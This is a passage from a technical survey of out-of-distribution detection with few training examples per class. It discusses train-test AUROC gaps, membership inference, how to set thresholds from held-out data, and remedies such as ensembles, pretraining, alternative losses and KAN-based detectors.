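Train-test AUROC can therefore be far above 50% even with more than a thousand examples per class. Better training would probably have narrowed the gap, since Hintersdorf and colleagues did not try to maximise accuracy, and Tajwar and colleagues' ResNet-34 reached 82.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with only 500 images per class. Each result comes from a single training run.

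The same study shows how a threshold suited to training images performs on other images. The researchers chose this threshold using a second network, trained in the same way on different images. The table gives the share of each group of images that the ResNet-18 accepted using MSP.

| Images | Accepted |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training | 92.3% |
| CIFAR-10, held-out | 44.8% |
| STL-10 (the same classes from another source) | 32.7% |
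| CIFAR-100 | 14.8% |
| SVHN | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10, held-out, with shuffled pixels | 58.4% |

This detector accepts 92% of training images and rejects 94% of house-number images, so its train-OOD AUROC must be at least 0.923 × 0.937, or 86%. That result is misleading, because in use the detector would reject 55% of new CIFAR-10 images and accept images with shuffled pixels more often than real ones. If the threshold were moved to accept exactly 95% of training images, the detector would still reject about 52% of held-out images, compared with 44% in the invented example.

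### What the gap is made of

Part of the train-test gap comes from held-out examples that the network misclassifies. *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) finds that confidence on misclassified images often differs between training and other data. On correctly classified images, confidence is often so close to 1 that it does little to distinguish the two.

Misclassified images explain only part of the gap between training and held-out scores for Hintersdorf and colleagues' ResNet-18. Even if the 30.6% of held-out images it misclassified had all scored below every training image, they would have contributed only 30.6 points to the train-test AUROC of 77.5%. The other 46.9 points must come from the 69.4% it classified correctly, so the AUROC between training images and these images was at least 46.9/69.4, or about 68%. Excluding misclassified held-out images would therefore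 not make training and held-out scores equivalent.

Examples also differ in difficulty. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) explains that some examples have a low loss even when the network never trained on them, while others keep a relatively high loss after training. A single threshold does not account for this difference. *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (2023) reports that OOD inputs generally have lower confidence than ID inputs, but that filtering on confidence also removes difficult training examples. So a low MSP can mean that an input is difficult, new to the network or OOD.

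Some training techniques widen the gap between training and test images without harming accuracy. Label smoothing, for example, trains the network towards a target slightly below 1 for the correct class. On the ResNet-18, it raised test accuracy from 69.4% to 71.9%, but also raised MSP's train-test AUROC from 77.5% to 87.1%. The attack's threshold then accepted fewer images from almost every OOD set, but its acceptance rate for held-out CIFAR-10 images also fell, from 44.8% to 24.0%. The lower OOD acceptance rates therefore do not by themselves show better OOD detection.

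A train-test AUROC near 50% doesn't guarantee good detection either. When the same network was trained with a strong penalty on large weights, its train-test AUROC was 51%, but its accuracy was only 68% on training images and 58% on test images. Training and held-out scores became similar partly because the network fitted its training data poorly.

### Why the gap grows as n falls

Even a classifier that only averages feature vectors treats its own examples differently from new ones. Let V be the expected squared distance between an example and the true average of its class. Estimating that average from n independent examples increases a new example's expected squared distance by a fraction 1/n, but decreases a training example's by the same fraction:

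$$\text{training example: } V\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right) \qquad\qquad \text{new example: } V\left(1+\frac{1}{n}\right)$$

A training example is closer to its class average than a new example from the same class because it helped determine that average. With n = 1 training example per class, it is the average, so its distance is zero. With n = 5, the expected squared distance is 0.8V for a training example and 1.2V for a new one, where V is the variance within the class. With n = 500, the values are 0.998V and 1.002V. In a prototypical network, this difference raises a training example's logit for its own class relative to the others, so its maximum softmax probability (MSP) is also too high.

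The effect on AUROC can be large when there are many features. With 512 independent, normally distributed features of equal variance, distance to the class average separates training examples from new ones with an AUROC of almost 100% when there are 5 training examples per class, 67% when there are 50, and 52% when there are 500. Features in real networks are correlated, which makes the separation weaker, but the calculation still shows that testing a few-shot detector on its own support examples is unsafe even when the features are pretrained and fixed.

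In *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning* (2024), Tobaben, Ito and colleagues measured how membership inference depends on n. They trained only the last layer of a pretrained vision transformer on several image datasets. Their main attack, LiRA, compares the network's output for an example with the outputs of 256 other networks, about half of which were trained on that example. They scored the attack by its advantage, the share of training examples it identifies minus the share of other examples it wrongly labels as training examples.

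The advantage fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples per class, so quadrupling n halved it. Tobaben and colleagues derived the same rule for a classifier based on class averages. One example shifts the average by an amount proportional to 1/n, while the random variation from the other examples is proportional to 1/√n. The shift divided by the variation is therefore proportional to 1/√n.

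This rule should not be applied to the train-test AUROC of MSP, because LiRA compares each example with itself across many networks, while an MSP threshold compares different examples, whose difficulty varies whatever n is. The rule also underestimated the attack's success in published results for networks trained from scratch. It describes averages, and on one medical dataset the advantage for the most exposed training example fell much more slowly, at about n^−0.27.

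### The opposite error in membership inference

Membership researchers can make the opposite mistake of reading a difference between distributions as an effect of training. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) describes tests in which the supposed training texts were written before a certain date and the other texts after it. A method that never uses the model can separate the two groups by looking for signs of when each text was written. According to *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024), several studies found that current attacks were largely ineffective once such differences were removed.

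One check is to repeat the test with a model trained on neither group. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses such a "blind" model and counts only accuracy above the blind model's as evidence of membership. Comparing training examples with held-out ID examples serves a similar purpose in OOD detection, because it measures how much of the train-OOD difference arises without any change of distribution.

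This only works if the held-out examples come from the training distribution. If a hospital trains on last year's scans and holds out this year's, a new scanner could lower the held-out scores, and the user might blame the small training set. Splitting one collection at random before training avoids this problem. All scans of the same patient should go on the same side of the split, or the held-out scores will be too high.

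### Setting a threshold with few held-out examples

Suppose a user has m held-out ID scores and puts the threshold at the lowest of them. Let R be the share of future ID inputs that fall below it. For R to exceed some value r, all m held-out scores must lie above the lowest fraction r of the ID distribution. Each score does so with probability 1 − r, so

$$P(R>r)=(1-r)^m$$

The fraction of in-distribution (ID) inputs that the threshold rejects follows a Beta distribution with parameters 1 and m, whose mean is 1/(m + 1). For m = 20, the expected rejection rate is 1/21, or 4.8%. The probability that the threshold rejects more than a fraction r of ID inputs is (1 − r)²⁰. This probability is 36% for r = 5%, and it falls to 5% at r = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 13.9%.

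If the threshold is at the k-th lowest score, the rejection rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and m + 1 − k. The table compares several choices.

| Held-out examples | Threshold | Expected rejection rate | Rate exceeded one time in twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | lowest score | 9.1% | 25.9% |
| 20 | lowest score | 4.8% | 13.9% |
| 59 | lowest score | 1.7% | 5.0% |
| 100 | 5th lowest | 5.0% | 8.9% |
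| 1,000 | 50th lowest | 5.0% | 6.2% |

A user who wants 95% confidence that the detector will reject at most 5% of ID inputs needs at least 59 held-out examples. With 59, the expected rejection rate is only 1.7%, so the threshold is lower than a user with plenty of data would choose, and the detector will accept more OOD inputs.

These results hold for any continuous score and any n, provided that the held-out examples were not used in training and that they and future ID inputs are independent draws from the same distribution. Raina and Schmah used their validation images to choose which version of each Bayesian network to keep. Reusing such images to set the threshold could make it slightly too high, because the chosen version happens to do well on them.

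A Beta distribution also gives the uncertainty when a user tests an existing threshold on new ID examples. The standard formula is the Clopper-Pearson interval, which Tobaben and colleagues use for the success rate of their attacks. If a threshold rejects one of 20 new ID examples, the 95% interval for its true rejection rate runs from 0.1% to 24.9%. Twenty examples are enough to detect a threshold that rejects half of all ID inputs, but not to distinguish a rate of 5% from one of 15%.

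### A hold-out set or cross-validation

Five-fold cross-validation gives held-out scores without permanently setting any examples aside. With ten classes of ten labelled examples each, the user divides the 100 examples into five groups of 20 and trains five classifiers, each on a different set of four groups. Scoring each classifier on the group it did not train on gives 100 held-out scores. The user can then train a final classifier on all 100 examples.

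The disadvantage is that none of the scores come from the final classifier. Each of the five networks was trained on eight examples per class instead of ten, so its scores on new ID inputs will probably be a little lower than the final classifier's. A threshold based on these scores will tend to be too low for the final classifier, which will then reject fewer ID inputs than planned but accept more OOD inputs. The Beta calculation is also no longer exact, because the scores come from five different networks, and any two of them share 60 of their 80 training examples.

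For a classifier based on class averages, leaving out one training example at a time gives a much more accurate estimate of how far new examples fall from their class average than reusing the training examples does. With five examples per class, the expected squared distance for a new example is 1.2V, where V is the variance within the class. Reusing the training examples gives 0.8V, while measuring each example's distance to the average of the other four gives 1.25V. Leaving out one example at a time takes little computation when only the last layer needs training.

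Cross-validation is probably the better choice for most users with about ten examples per class, since a 20-example hold-out set removes a fifth of the training data and still gives a very uncertain estimate of the rejection rate. A hold-out set is better when the user needs a stated limit on the rejection rate of one particular classifier. That limit no longer applies if the user then adds the held-out examples to the training set and retrains.

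When researchers estimate AUROC by cross-validation, they should calculate it separately for each classifier and then average. Pooling the scores would compare ID scores from one network with OOD scores from another, which never happens in use and can distort the result if the networks differ in overall confidence.

### What to report

Repeating an experiment with new random seeds on the same few training examples does not measure the variation caused by the choice of examples. Suppose the choice of examples gives the AUROC a standard deviation of 4 points and the seed adds an independent standard deviation of 3 points. The table shows how the standard error of the average AUROC depends on how a researcher allocates the training runs.

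| Training subsets | Seeds per subset | Total runs | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 4.2 points |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 2.2 points |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 2.0 points |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 1.6 points |

In the first row, the spread between the five runs would suggest a standard error of only 1.3 points, because all five use the same subset. For a fixed number of runs, new subsets reduce the error more than new seeds do. Valdenegro-Toro uses five random training sets per size but trains only one model on each, so his results can't separate variation between subsets from variation between seeds. Running at least two seeds on some of the subsets would make it possible to estimate each.

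A report on detection with few examples per class should include the following:

- The three AUROCs at every n, with test-OOD AUROC as the main result. Train-test AUROC shows how misleading the training scores would have been.
- Classification accuracy on the held-out ID examples, and whether the AUROC includes those that the classifier got wrong.
- The number of training subsets and seeds, with the spread across each, and the number of weight updates at each n.
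- Separate results for every OOD dataset, not only an average.
- The number of held-out examples behind the threshold and how the researchers chose it.
- The share of ID inputs rejected and the share of OOD inputs accepted at that threshold, and which class counts as positive.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend using one threshold for all OOD datasets. When n is small, researchers should also set a new threshold for each training subset, using only the held-out examples that a user with that much data would have.

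## What recovers detection without more labelled examples

A user with few examples per class can still recover some detection performance by starting from a public pretrained network, training with a different loss or, if there is computing time, averaging. All three change the network that produces the probabilities. A user who has to keep the network can still replace MSP and entropy with another score.

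### Averaging several networks

Many different networks fit a small training set equally well, but nothing in training makes their predictions agree on an unfamiliar image. Averaging their probabilities turns the disagreement into low confidence. Suppose one network gives an image probabilities of (0.99, 0.01) and another gives it (0.01, 0.99). Each prediction has an entropy of only 0.06 nats, so a detector using either network alone would accept the image as in-distribution. Their average is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 0.69 nats, the maximum for two classes.

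For M networks with predictions p⁽¹⁾ to p⁽ᴹ⁾, the averaged predictive entropy splits exactly into two parts:

$$H\!\left[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}p^{(m)}\right]=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H\!\left[p^{(m)}\right]+I$$

The sum on the right is the expected entropy, the average of the networks' entropies. The remainder, I, is the mutual information, which measures how much the networks' predictions differ. It is zero when they all give the same probabilities and cannot exceed log M.

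| Predictions of the two networks | Averaged entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.99, 0.01) and (0.99, 0.01) | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99) | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.64 |

An entropy of 0.69 in the averaged prediction can therefore come from an ambiguous ID image, such as a digit halfway between 1 and 7, or from an OOD image on which the networks disagree. Kirsch, Mukhoti and colleagues objected in 2021 that entropy confuses these two cases. The problem is worst with a single network, which has no mutual information. If a tenth of the ID inputs in a two-class task are perfectly ambiguous, their MSP is 0.5, the lowest possible value. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs must then accept an MSP of 0.5, so it accepts every OOD input too.

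Pearce and colleagues agree that overlapping classes shrink the region in which softmax confidence can detect OOD inputs, but they reply that Kirsch's group concentrated on tasks with many ambiguous inputs, while the standard image datasets have few. Raina and Schmah's MNIST experiments mostly support this reply. Across four OOD datasets and three training-set sizes, mutual information did better than averaged entropy in only one of the twelve comparisons.

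In the one case where mutual information did better, however, the gap was large. With 40 digits per class and handwritten Japanese characters as OOD data, its AUROC was 86.1%, compared with 75.3% for averaged entropy. With thresholds set to catch 95% of the characters, mutual information wrongly flagged 43.7% of digits and averaged entropy flagged 86.2%. Networks with so little training data may have been unsure about many ordinary digits, which would have raised the expected entropy of ID images. With 80 digits per class, the two scores had the same AUROC.

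Mutual information can also fail badly. On CIFAR-10, with a Bayesian network that started from pretrained weights, its AUROC against photographs of textures was only 56.4%, compared with 96.9% for averaged entropy. A mutual-information threshold that caught 95% of the textures also flagged 54.9% of the CIFAR-10 images. These figures imply that the 55% of CIFAR-10 images with the most mutual information each scored higher, on average, than over three quarters of the textures. Averaged entropy is the safer choice unless the classes are known to overlap.

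### How the prior affects a Bayesian network

A Bayesian neural network starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over its weights, and the training data then narrow it. For MNIST, Raina and Schmah built the prior from a wide and a narrow Gaussian, both centred on zero, and tuned their widths. The narrow Gaussian pulls most weights towards zero, while the wide one allows a few to be large.

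The prior matters most when data are scarce. If a last layer receives 512 features, the feature vectors of 50 training examples span at most 50 directions. The examples contain no information about the last-layer weights in the other directions, of which there are at least 462, so the weights keep their prior distribution there. The feature vector of an OOD image with unfamiliar features may point mostly in those directions, in which case the width of the prior determines how much the sampled networks' predictions differ.

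A prior that is too narrow can do the same harm as extra data did in the earlier two-class example of a Bayesian score. Making the prior ten times narrower, with the mean logit differences unchanged, cuts the variances of those differences to a hundredth, and the OOD input again gets a higher averaged MSP than the ID input. A prior that is too wide is also a problem, because the networks then disagree about new ID images as well.

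An ensemble has no explicit prior, but its random initial weights play a similar role. Its networks usually all train on the same examples, so averaging their predictions can't remove mistakes that come from those examples. In Mulder and colleagues' brain-signal experiments, an ensemble of five networks helped only slightly.

Both methods require extra computation. An ensemble of five takes five times as long to train and to use, and Raina and Schmah drew 500 sets of weights for every Bayesian score. The extra computation was worthwhile on MNIST, but it raised AUROC by less than a point on CIFAR-10, where pretrained weights already provided good features.

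### Starting from pretrained features

A pretrained model has done most of its learning on another dataset. To fine-tune it, the user loads its weights, replaces the last layer with one for the new classes, and continues training, usually with a small learning rate. The user can also freeze the earlier layers and train only the new one. With 512 features and ten classes, the new layer has 5,130 parameters, compared with about 11 million in a whole ResNet-18.

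Freezing the features limits how many accidental details the classifier can pick up. Among 512 features that are on or off at random, only about one would perfectly separate two classes of five examples each. A network that learns its features from the same ten examples can choose from far more candidates. The frozen features also represent variation that the few examples don't contain, such as angles and backgrounds in the pretraining images.

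Better features should help both terms of the accuracy equation by reducing the share of misclassified ID images and separating the correctly classified ones from OOD images. Pearce and colleagues' results fit this. Softmax entropy gave an average AUROC of 88.4% for networks trained from scratch on five small-image datasets and 99.5% for pretrained networks fine-tuned on five other datasets. A density score computed from the last-layer features rose from 92.6% to almost 100%. Not all of the 11-point gap in the entropy results comes from pretraining, because the datasets and networks differed between the two groups and the OOD images for the pretrained networks were easy.

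Accuracy does not explain the differences among the pretrained networks. The pet breed classifier had the lowest accuracy, 92.5%, but perfect detection. The bean plant classifier had an accuracy of 94.1% and the lowest AUROC, 96.8% by MSP and 98.2% by entropy. Part of this shortfall came from rounding, because many probabilities were too close to 1 to rank. Dividing the logits by ten before computing the entropy raised the AUROC to 99.0%. This correction is worth trying on any fine-tuned network because it needs only one line of code and no data.

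Near-OOD inputs remain harder to detect. In Mehta and colleagues' few-shot experiments, a fine-tuned network's AUROC on other classes from the same dataset stayed below 75%. Pretraining also helps little when the pretraining task didn't require the details that distinguish the new classes, as with the aircraft models in Kvinge and colleagues' tests. Vision-language models rely on pretraining most heavily and have the same weakness on unusual images.

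Fine-tuning all the weights on a few examples can also undo some of the benefit of pretraining, since a network with 11 million adjustable weights can easily replace general features with accidental ones. Raina and Schmah's Bayesian network addresses this by centring its prior on the pretrained weights, so the training data must provide evidence for moving away from them. Pretraining then supplies prior knowledge that a small dataset can't, and the prior is less arbitrary than one centred on zero.

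### IsoMax and other losses

Changing the loss requires no extra data and almost no extra computation, but the user has to retrain the network. Macêdo's IsoMax replaces the usual logits with distances. Training learns a centre c<sub>k</sub> for each class, and the probabilities are

$$p_k(x)=\frac{e^{-s\,\lVert f(x)-c_k\rVert}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{-s\,\lVert f(x)-c_j\rVert}}$$

where f(x) is the feature vector. The scale s is 10 during training and 1 when computing entropy for detection.

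Suppose an image lies at distances 1, 2 and 2 from three class centres. With s = 10, the nearest class has probability 0.9999, so the training loss is almost zero and further training moves the features little. With s = 1, the probabilities are 0.576, 0.212 and 0.212, and the entropy is 0.98 nats out of a possible 1.10. The network can therefore fit its training data without the extreme logit differences that ordinary training encourages, and the entropies spread over a wider range.

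IsoMax detected OOD images better than the usual loss at almost every training-set size Macêdo tested. But, as with prototypical networks, an image far from every centre can still get a confident prediction if one centre is clearly nearer than the others.

Another method, focal loss, multiplies each example's cross-entropy by (1 − p<sub>y</sub>)<sup>γ</sup>, where p<sub>y</sub> is the predicted probability of the correct class. With γ = 2, an example at p<sub>y</sub> = 0.9 has 1% of its ordinary loss, so raising its confidence further barely reduces the loss. An adaptive version adjusts γ during training according to how closely confidence matches accuracy on held-out examples.

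### Generative cross-entropy

A newer loss compares the images in a batch with one another. Zhan, Zhou and Shen (2026), in *Towards Accurate and Calibrated Classification*, divide each class probability by the sum of that class's probabilities over the batch. For an image x<sub>i</sub> of class y in a batch of B images, their generative cross-entropy is

$$L_i=-\log\frac{p_y(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}p_y(x_j)}$$

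Ordinary cross-entropy is low when the correct class has a high probability for a given image. Generative cross-entropy is low when the image has a large share of the batch's total probability for its class. Take a batch of two images, where A belongs to class 1 and B to class 2:

| Image | Probabilities for classes 1 and 2 | Cross-entropy | Share of its class's total | Generative cross-entropy |
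|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.9 of 1.5, or 60% | 0.51 |
| B | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.4 of 0.5, or 80% | 0.22 |

The network misclassifies B, so B has a high cross-entropy. B's generative cross-entropy is low because B is still a much better candidate for class 2 than A is. A has a higher loss than before because the network also assigns B a high probability of being in class 1.

Zhan and colleagues show that their loss equals cross-entropy plus a term that depends only on each class's total probability in the batch. They argue that this term discourages overconfidence. The argument is incomplete, because each image's probabilities add up to 1, so one class's total can fall only if another rises. When every class's total equals its number of images in the batch, the extra term has zero gradient with respect to the logits, so the loss changes them in the same direction as ordinary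 cross-entropy. A network that fits a handful of examples perfectly is almost exactly in this state. Any benefit must therefore come from earlier in training or from batches in which the totals don't match the image counts.

The measured results are more convincing than this explanation. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and entropy as the score, generative cross-entropy raised AUROC from 88.4% to 94.9% on far-OOD images (SVHN) and from 86.2% to 87.2% on near-OOD images (CIFAR-100).

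These figures probably do not come from small training sets. Zhan and colleagues trained some networks on subsets of 2,000 and 5,000 images, but they do not state the training-set size for the OOD test. Their baseline's near-OOD average of 86.2% is much closer to what networks achieve with all 50,000 images than to the 77.8% that Tajwar and colleagues' network, trained on 500 images per class, reached on CIFAR-100. With 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, or 200 per class, ordinary cross-entropy gave an accuracy of only 72.5%. If misclassified images had an AUROC of 55%, correctly classified ones would have needed 98% to bring the average to 86.2%, which is implausible.

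Another version of the paper reports results for four network types. The networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 training images set aside for validation, leaving 4,500 per class. The table gives the AUROC for detecting SVHN images by entropy.

| Network | Cross-entropy | Generative cross-entropy | Adaptive focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.7% | 90.3% | 96.0% |
| ResNet-110 | 81.3% | 89.6% | 95.9% |
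| Wide ResNet | 92.6% | 93.1% | 96.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | 88.4% | 92.4% | 95.4% |

Generative cross-entropy raised the AUROC by 0.4 to 8.3 points, with the largest gain where the baseline was weakest. Switching from ResNet-110 to the wide ResNet under ordinary cross-entropy raised it by 11.3 points, more than generative cross-entropy did on any network. Adaptive focal loss detected the house numbers best in all four cases, but it slightly raised the classification error on most of the networks. It also needs held-out examples throughout training, which a user with five examples per class can hardly spare.

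The evidence on generative cross-entropy for small training sets concerns accuracy. The table compares ResNet-50 networks trained on 2,000 images, with results averaged over five seeds, each using a different subset of the training data.

| Dataset | n | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy with label smoothing | Generative cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 200 | 72.5% | 73.1% | 76.6% |
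| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 31.2% | 30.8% | 32.1% |
| Mini-ImageNet | 20 | 24.9% | 27.0% | 27.8% |

The gain on CIFAR-10 is 4.1 points. If MSP's AUROC is 23 points lower on misclassified images than on correctly classified ones, as it was on ImageNet, the extra accuracy alone would raise the AUROC by only about one point. A larger increase would require better detection among the correctly classified images, the misclassified ones, or both. On CIFAR-100, the gain of 0.9 points is smaller than the variation between runs under ordinary cross-entropy.

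Not every alternative loss helps with little data. Supervised contrastive learning, which pulls the features of same-class images together and pushes those of other classes apart, was less accurate than cross-entropy on all three datasets. Its accuracy was 69.5% on CIFAR-10 and 23.4% on CIFAR-100. Zhan and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the shortage of same-class images.

### Maximum logit and nearest neighbours

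A user who can't retrain the classifier can still use its maximum logit as the score. The maximum logit keeps the overall level of the logits, which the softmax discards. This helps when OOD images activate the network only weakly, so that all their logits are low. The score needs no training examples and no computation beyond the classifier's own.

The maximum logit fails when OOD images produce unusually large logits, as the Omniglot characters did in Raina and Schmah's ordinary network. Averaging the logits over many sets of weights, as their Bayesian version does, can fix this, because it reduces the large logits when the sampled networks disagree about which class should have them. On the same characters at 40 digits per class, the maximum logit had an AUROC of 5.6% with the ordinary network and 99.9% with the Bayesian one.

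The whole logit vector can reveal differences that no single logit shows. Raina and Schmah give the example of a picture of clothing that the network labelled "2". Its logit for 2 was not unusual for a real 2, but the combination of its logits for 0, 2 and 8 was unusual. A nearest-neighbour score can detect such a combination because it measures the distance to stored training examples across all ten logits.

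The number of neighbours must suit the number of examples, because a setting that works well with thousands of examples can reverse the ranking of ID and OOD inputs when there are only a handful. Suppose two classes have five examples each, one class at 0 and the other at 10 on a line. A new ID example at 0 has five neighbours at distance 0 and five at distance 10, while an OOD input at 5 has all ten at distance 5. The distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour is 0 for the ID example and 5 for the OOD input, so the score correctly ranks the OOD input as farther from the training data. The distance to the tenth-nearest is 10 for the ID example and still 5 for the OOD input, so the score ranks the ID example as farther away.

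### Why Mahalanobis distance needs many examples

The Mahalanobis detector measures distance differently in each direction of the feature space. For a feature vector h and a class average m<sub>k</sub>, the squared distance is

$$d_k^2=(h-m_k)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-m_k)$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features around their class averages. Its inverse gives a deviation little weight in directions where training examples vary widely and a lot of weight where they hardly vary.

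For d features, Σ has d(d + 1)/2 separate entries, which is 131,328 for 512 features. With ten classes, the matrix has no inverse unless there are at least 522 examples, because estimating the class averages uses up ten of them. Even with more than 522, the estimate can be poor. Suppose the features truly have a variance of 1 in every direction and are uncorrelated. Random matrix theory gives the approximate range of variances that an estimated Σ would show:

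| Training images (ten classes) | Lowest estimated variance | Highest estimated variance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 2.96 | 37 |
| 5,000 | 0.46 | 1.74 | 3.8 |
| 50,000 | 0.81 | 1.21 | 1.5 |

With 100 images per class, the detector would give some directions 37 times as much weight as others, even though all should count equally. Inverting the covariance estimate makes this worse because it gives the most weight to the directions whose variance is most underestimated. New in-distribution images still vary by the true amount in those directions, so they appear far from their class.

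A user with few examples can estimate fewer entries of the covariance matrix Σ. Ignoring the correlations leaves only the 512 variances. Mixing Σ with a multiple of the identity matrix pulls the estimated variances towards each other and makes the matrix invertible. Using the ten logits instead of the features leaves only 55 entries to estimate, although the logits contain less information. Raina and Schmah avoided estimating a covariance matrix by using ordinary distances in logit space.

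Mahalanobis can perform worse than MSP even with full training sets. *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* (Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) lists average AUROCs in that setting. On CIFAR-10, Mahalanobis had 87.9% and MSP had 89.8%. On CIFAR-100, Mahalanobis had 65.8% and MSP had 78.6%, a gap of about 13 points.

### A detector tested with five examples per class

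Canevaro and colleagues designed a detector that hardly depends on the number of examples it receives. It uses a Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN), in which every connection between neurons has its own adjustable curve instead of a single weight. Each curve consists of many short overlapping pieces, and training on an example changes only the pieces near that example's feature values, a property Canevaro and colleagues call local neuroplasticity.

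The detector works on features from the classifier. It starts with two identical Kolmogorov-Arnold networks and trains only one of them, on the in-distribution features. For a new image, it compares the outputs of matching curves in the two networks. Large differences mean that the image falls on pieces of the curves that training changed, so it resembles the training data; otherwise, the detector marks it as OOD. The score is the median difference over all the curves, which limits the influence of the few pieces that happened to start near their final values.

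Because each curve receives only one feature, a KAN can't detect when familiar values occur in an unfamiliar combination. Canevaro and colleagues therefore divide the training examples into groups, train one KAN on each and use the highest score. On CIFAR-10, using ten groups instead of one raised the AUROC from 46.1% to 94.1%. A record of which feature values had occurred in training, without the smooth curves, reached 85.3%.

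They then reduced the number of training examples available to this detector and three others. ViM adds an extra logit for the part of the feature vector that lies outside the main directions of the training features, and NAC uses how often neurons reach particular activation levels on the training examples. The table gives AUROCs averaged over six OOD datasets, where n counts only the examples available to the detector. MSP's AUROC is constant because MSP uses no training data once the classifier is trained.

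| Detector | CIFAR-10, n = 5,000 | n = 500 | n = 50 | n = 5 | CIFAR-100, n = 500 | n = 50 | n = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 89.8 | 89.8 | 89.8 | 89.8 | 78.6 | 78.6 | 78.6 |
| ViM | 91.9 | 91.7 | 88.7 | 76.4 | 79.5 | 78.8 | 67.1 |
| Nearest neighbours | 92.2 | 91.7 | 88.9 | 8.2 | 81.7 | 80.1 | 27.0 |
| NAC | 87.1 | 89.7 | 93.1 | 89.3 | 80.8 | 81.7 | 81.0 |
| KAN | 94.1 | 94.0 | 93.9 | 93.2 | 83.4 | 83.1 | 81.4 |

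The KAN detector lost less than a point on CIFAR-10 and two points on CIFAR-100. But the classifier that supplied its features almost certainly kept its full training set of 5,000 images per class. Canevaro and colleagues used the benchmark's pretrained ResNet-18 networks, which have an accuracy of about 95% on CIFAR-10, and describe the classifier's training as independent of the detector. They do not mention training new classifiers for this test. A classifier trained on only five images per class would produce much worse features, and the experiment does not measure how well the KAN detector would work with them.

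The test does apply to someone who downloads a trained classifier without its training data and has only a few examples of each class. There, the KAN detector beats MSP by about three points at n = 5, while ViM scores more than eleven points below MSP on both datasets. ViM's decline makes sense because 50 images span at most 50 of the network's 512 feature directions, and new ID images vary in many of the others.

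Nearest neighbours probably collapsed because the number of neighbours was fixed. An AUROC of 8.2% means that the score separates ID from OOD images very well but in the wrong direction, as in the example with two classes on a line. The figures are consistent with a setting of about 50 neighbours. With 50 examples per class, the 50th neighbour can still belong to the image's own class, and the AUROC was near its full-data value on both datasets. With five per class, the 50th neighbour must belong to another class. Using four or fewer neighbours might restore much of the performance, so this result is weak evidence that nearest neighbours can't work with five examples per class.

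The KAN detector also has limits with full data. Its advantage on CIFAR-100 came from far-OOD images, where its AUROC was 86.6% and MSP's was 77.8%. On near-OOD images it did worse than MSP, at 77.2% compared with 80.3%. On hospital records, with patients over 70 as ID and younger patients as OOD, it and the other detectors tested performed at chance. The detector took 2.2 milliseconds per image, about 13 times as long as nearest neighbours. Canevaro and colleagues chose its settings with a validation set, and a user with five examples per class has no comparable data to tune on.

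### What each remedy requires

Every detector needs held-out ID examples to set its threshold. The last column of the table lists what else they are needed for.

| Remedy | Extra computation | Outside data | Retraining the classifier | Other use of held-out examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | one full training run and one prediction per network | none | yes | none |
| Bayesian network | up to hundreds of predictions per input | none, unless the prior comes from pretraining | yes | tuning the prior |
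| Pretraining | little, if a public network exists | a large dataset, usually someone else's | last layer or all layers | deciding how long to train |
| IsoMax, generative cross-entropy | almost none | none | yes | none |
| Adaptive focal loss | about 14% more training time on ResNet-50 | none | yes | adjusting the loss during training |
| Maximum logit | none | none | no | none |
| Nearest neighbours | a search through stored examples | none | no | choosing the number of neighbours |
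| Mahalanobis | one covariance matrix and its inverse | none | no | choosing how to simplify the matrix |
| KAN detector | training small extra networks | none | no | choosing the groups and curve settings |

Pretraining is the natural starting point if a suitable public network exists, because it improves both classification and detection and takes no labelled examples away from training. Without such a network, averaging has the best direct evidence at small n, although it comes mainly from MNIST. The changed losses need less compute, but apart from Macêdo's curves for IsoMax, their OOD results come from training sets that are large or of unstated size. Replacing the score is the only option when the classifier is fixed, but it can't recover differences that the network's features don't contain.

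Remedies can also reinforce each other. Raina and Schmah's CIFAR-10 networks all started from pretrained weights and were trained on about 400 images per class. The table shows averages over four OOD datasets. Its last column gives the share of CIFAR-10 images wrongly flagged as OOD when each score's threshold is set to detect 95% of OOD images.

| Network and score | AUROC | CIFAR-10 images flagged |
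|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, softmax entropy | 90.5% | 33.9% |
| Ordinary, maximum logit | 90.7% | 33.3% |
| Bayesian, averaged predictive entropy | 91.2% | 32.8% |
| Bayesian, maximum of the averaged logits | 92.6% | 28.0% |

Changing only the score or only the network reduced false alarms by about one point or less, but changing both reduced them by six points. Each result comes from a single training run, so the sizes of the gains are uncertain.

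Choosing among remedies also requires data. With 20 held-out ID examples and plenty of OOD images, an AUROC of 80% has a standard error of about 5 points. Testing two detectors on the same examples gives a somewhat more precise estimate of the difference between them, but gains of one or two points would still be hard to detect. The user would also need OOD images that resemble those the system will receive. With so few examples, a user will usually do better to choose a remedy based on published tests on similar data and keep the held-out examples for setting the threshold.
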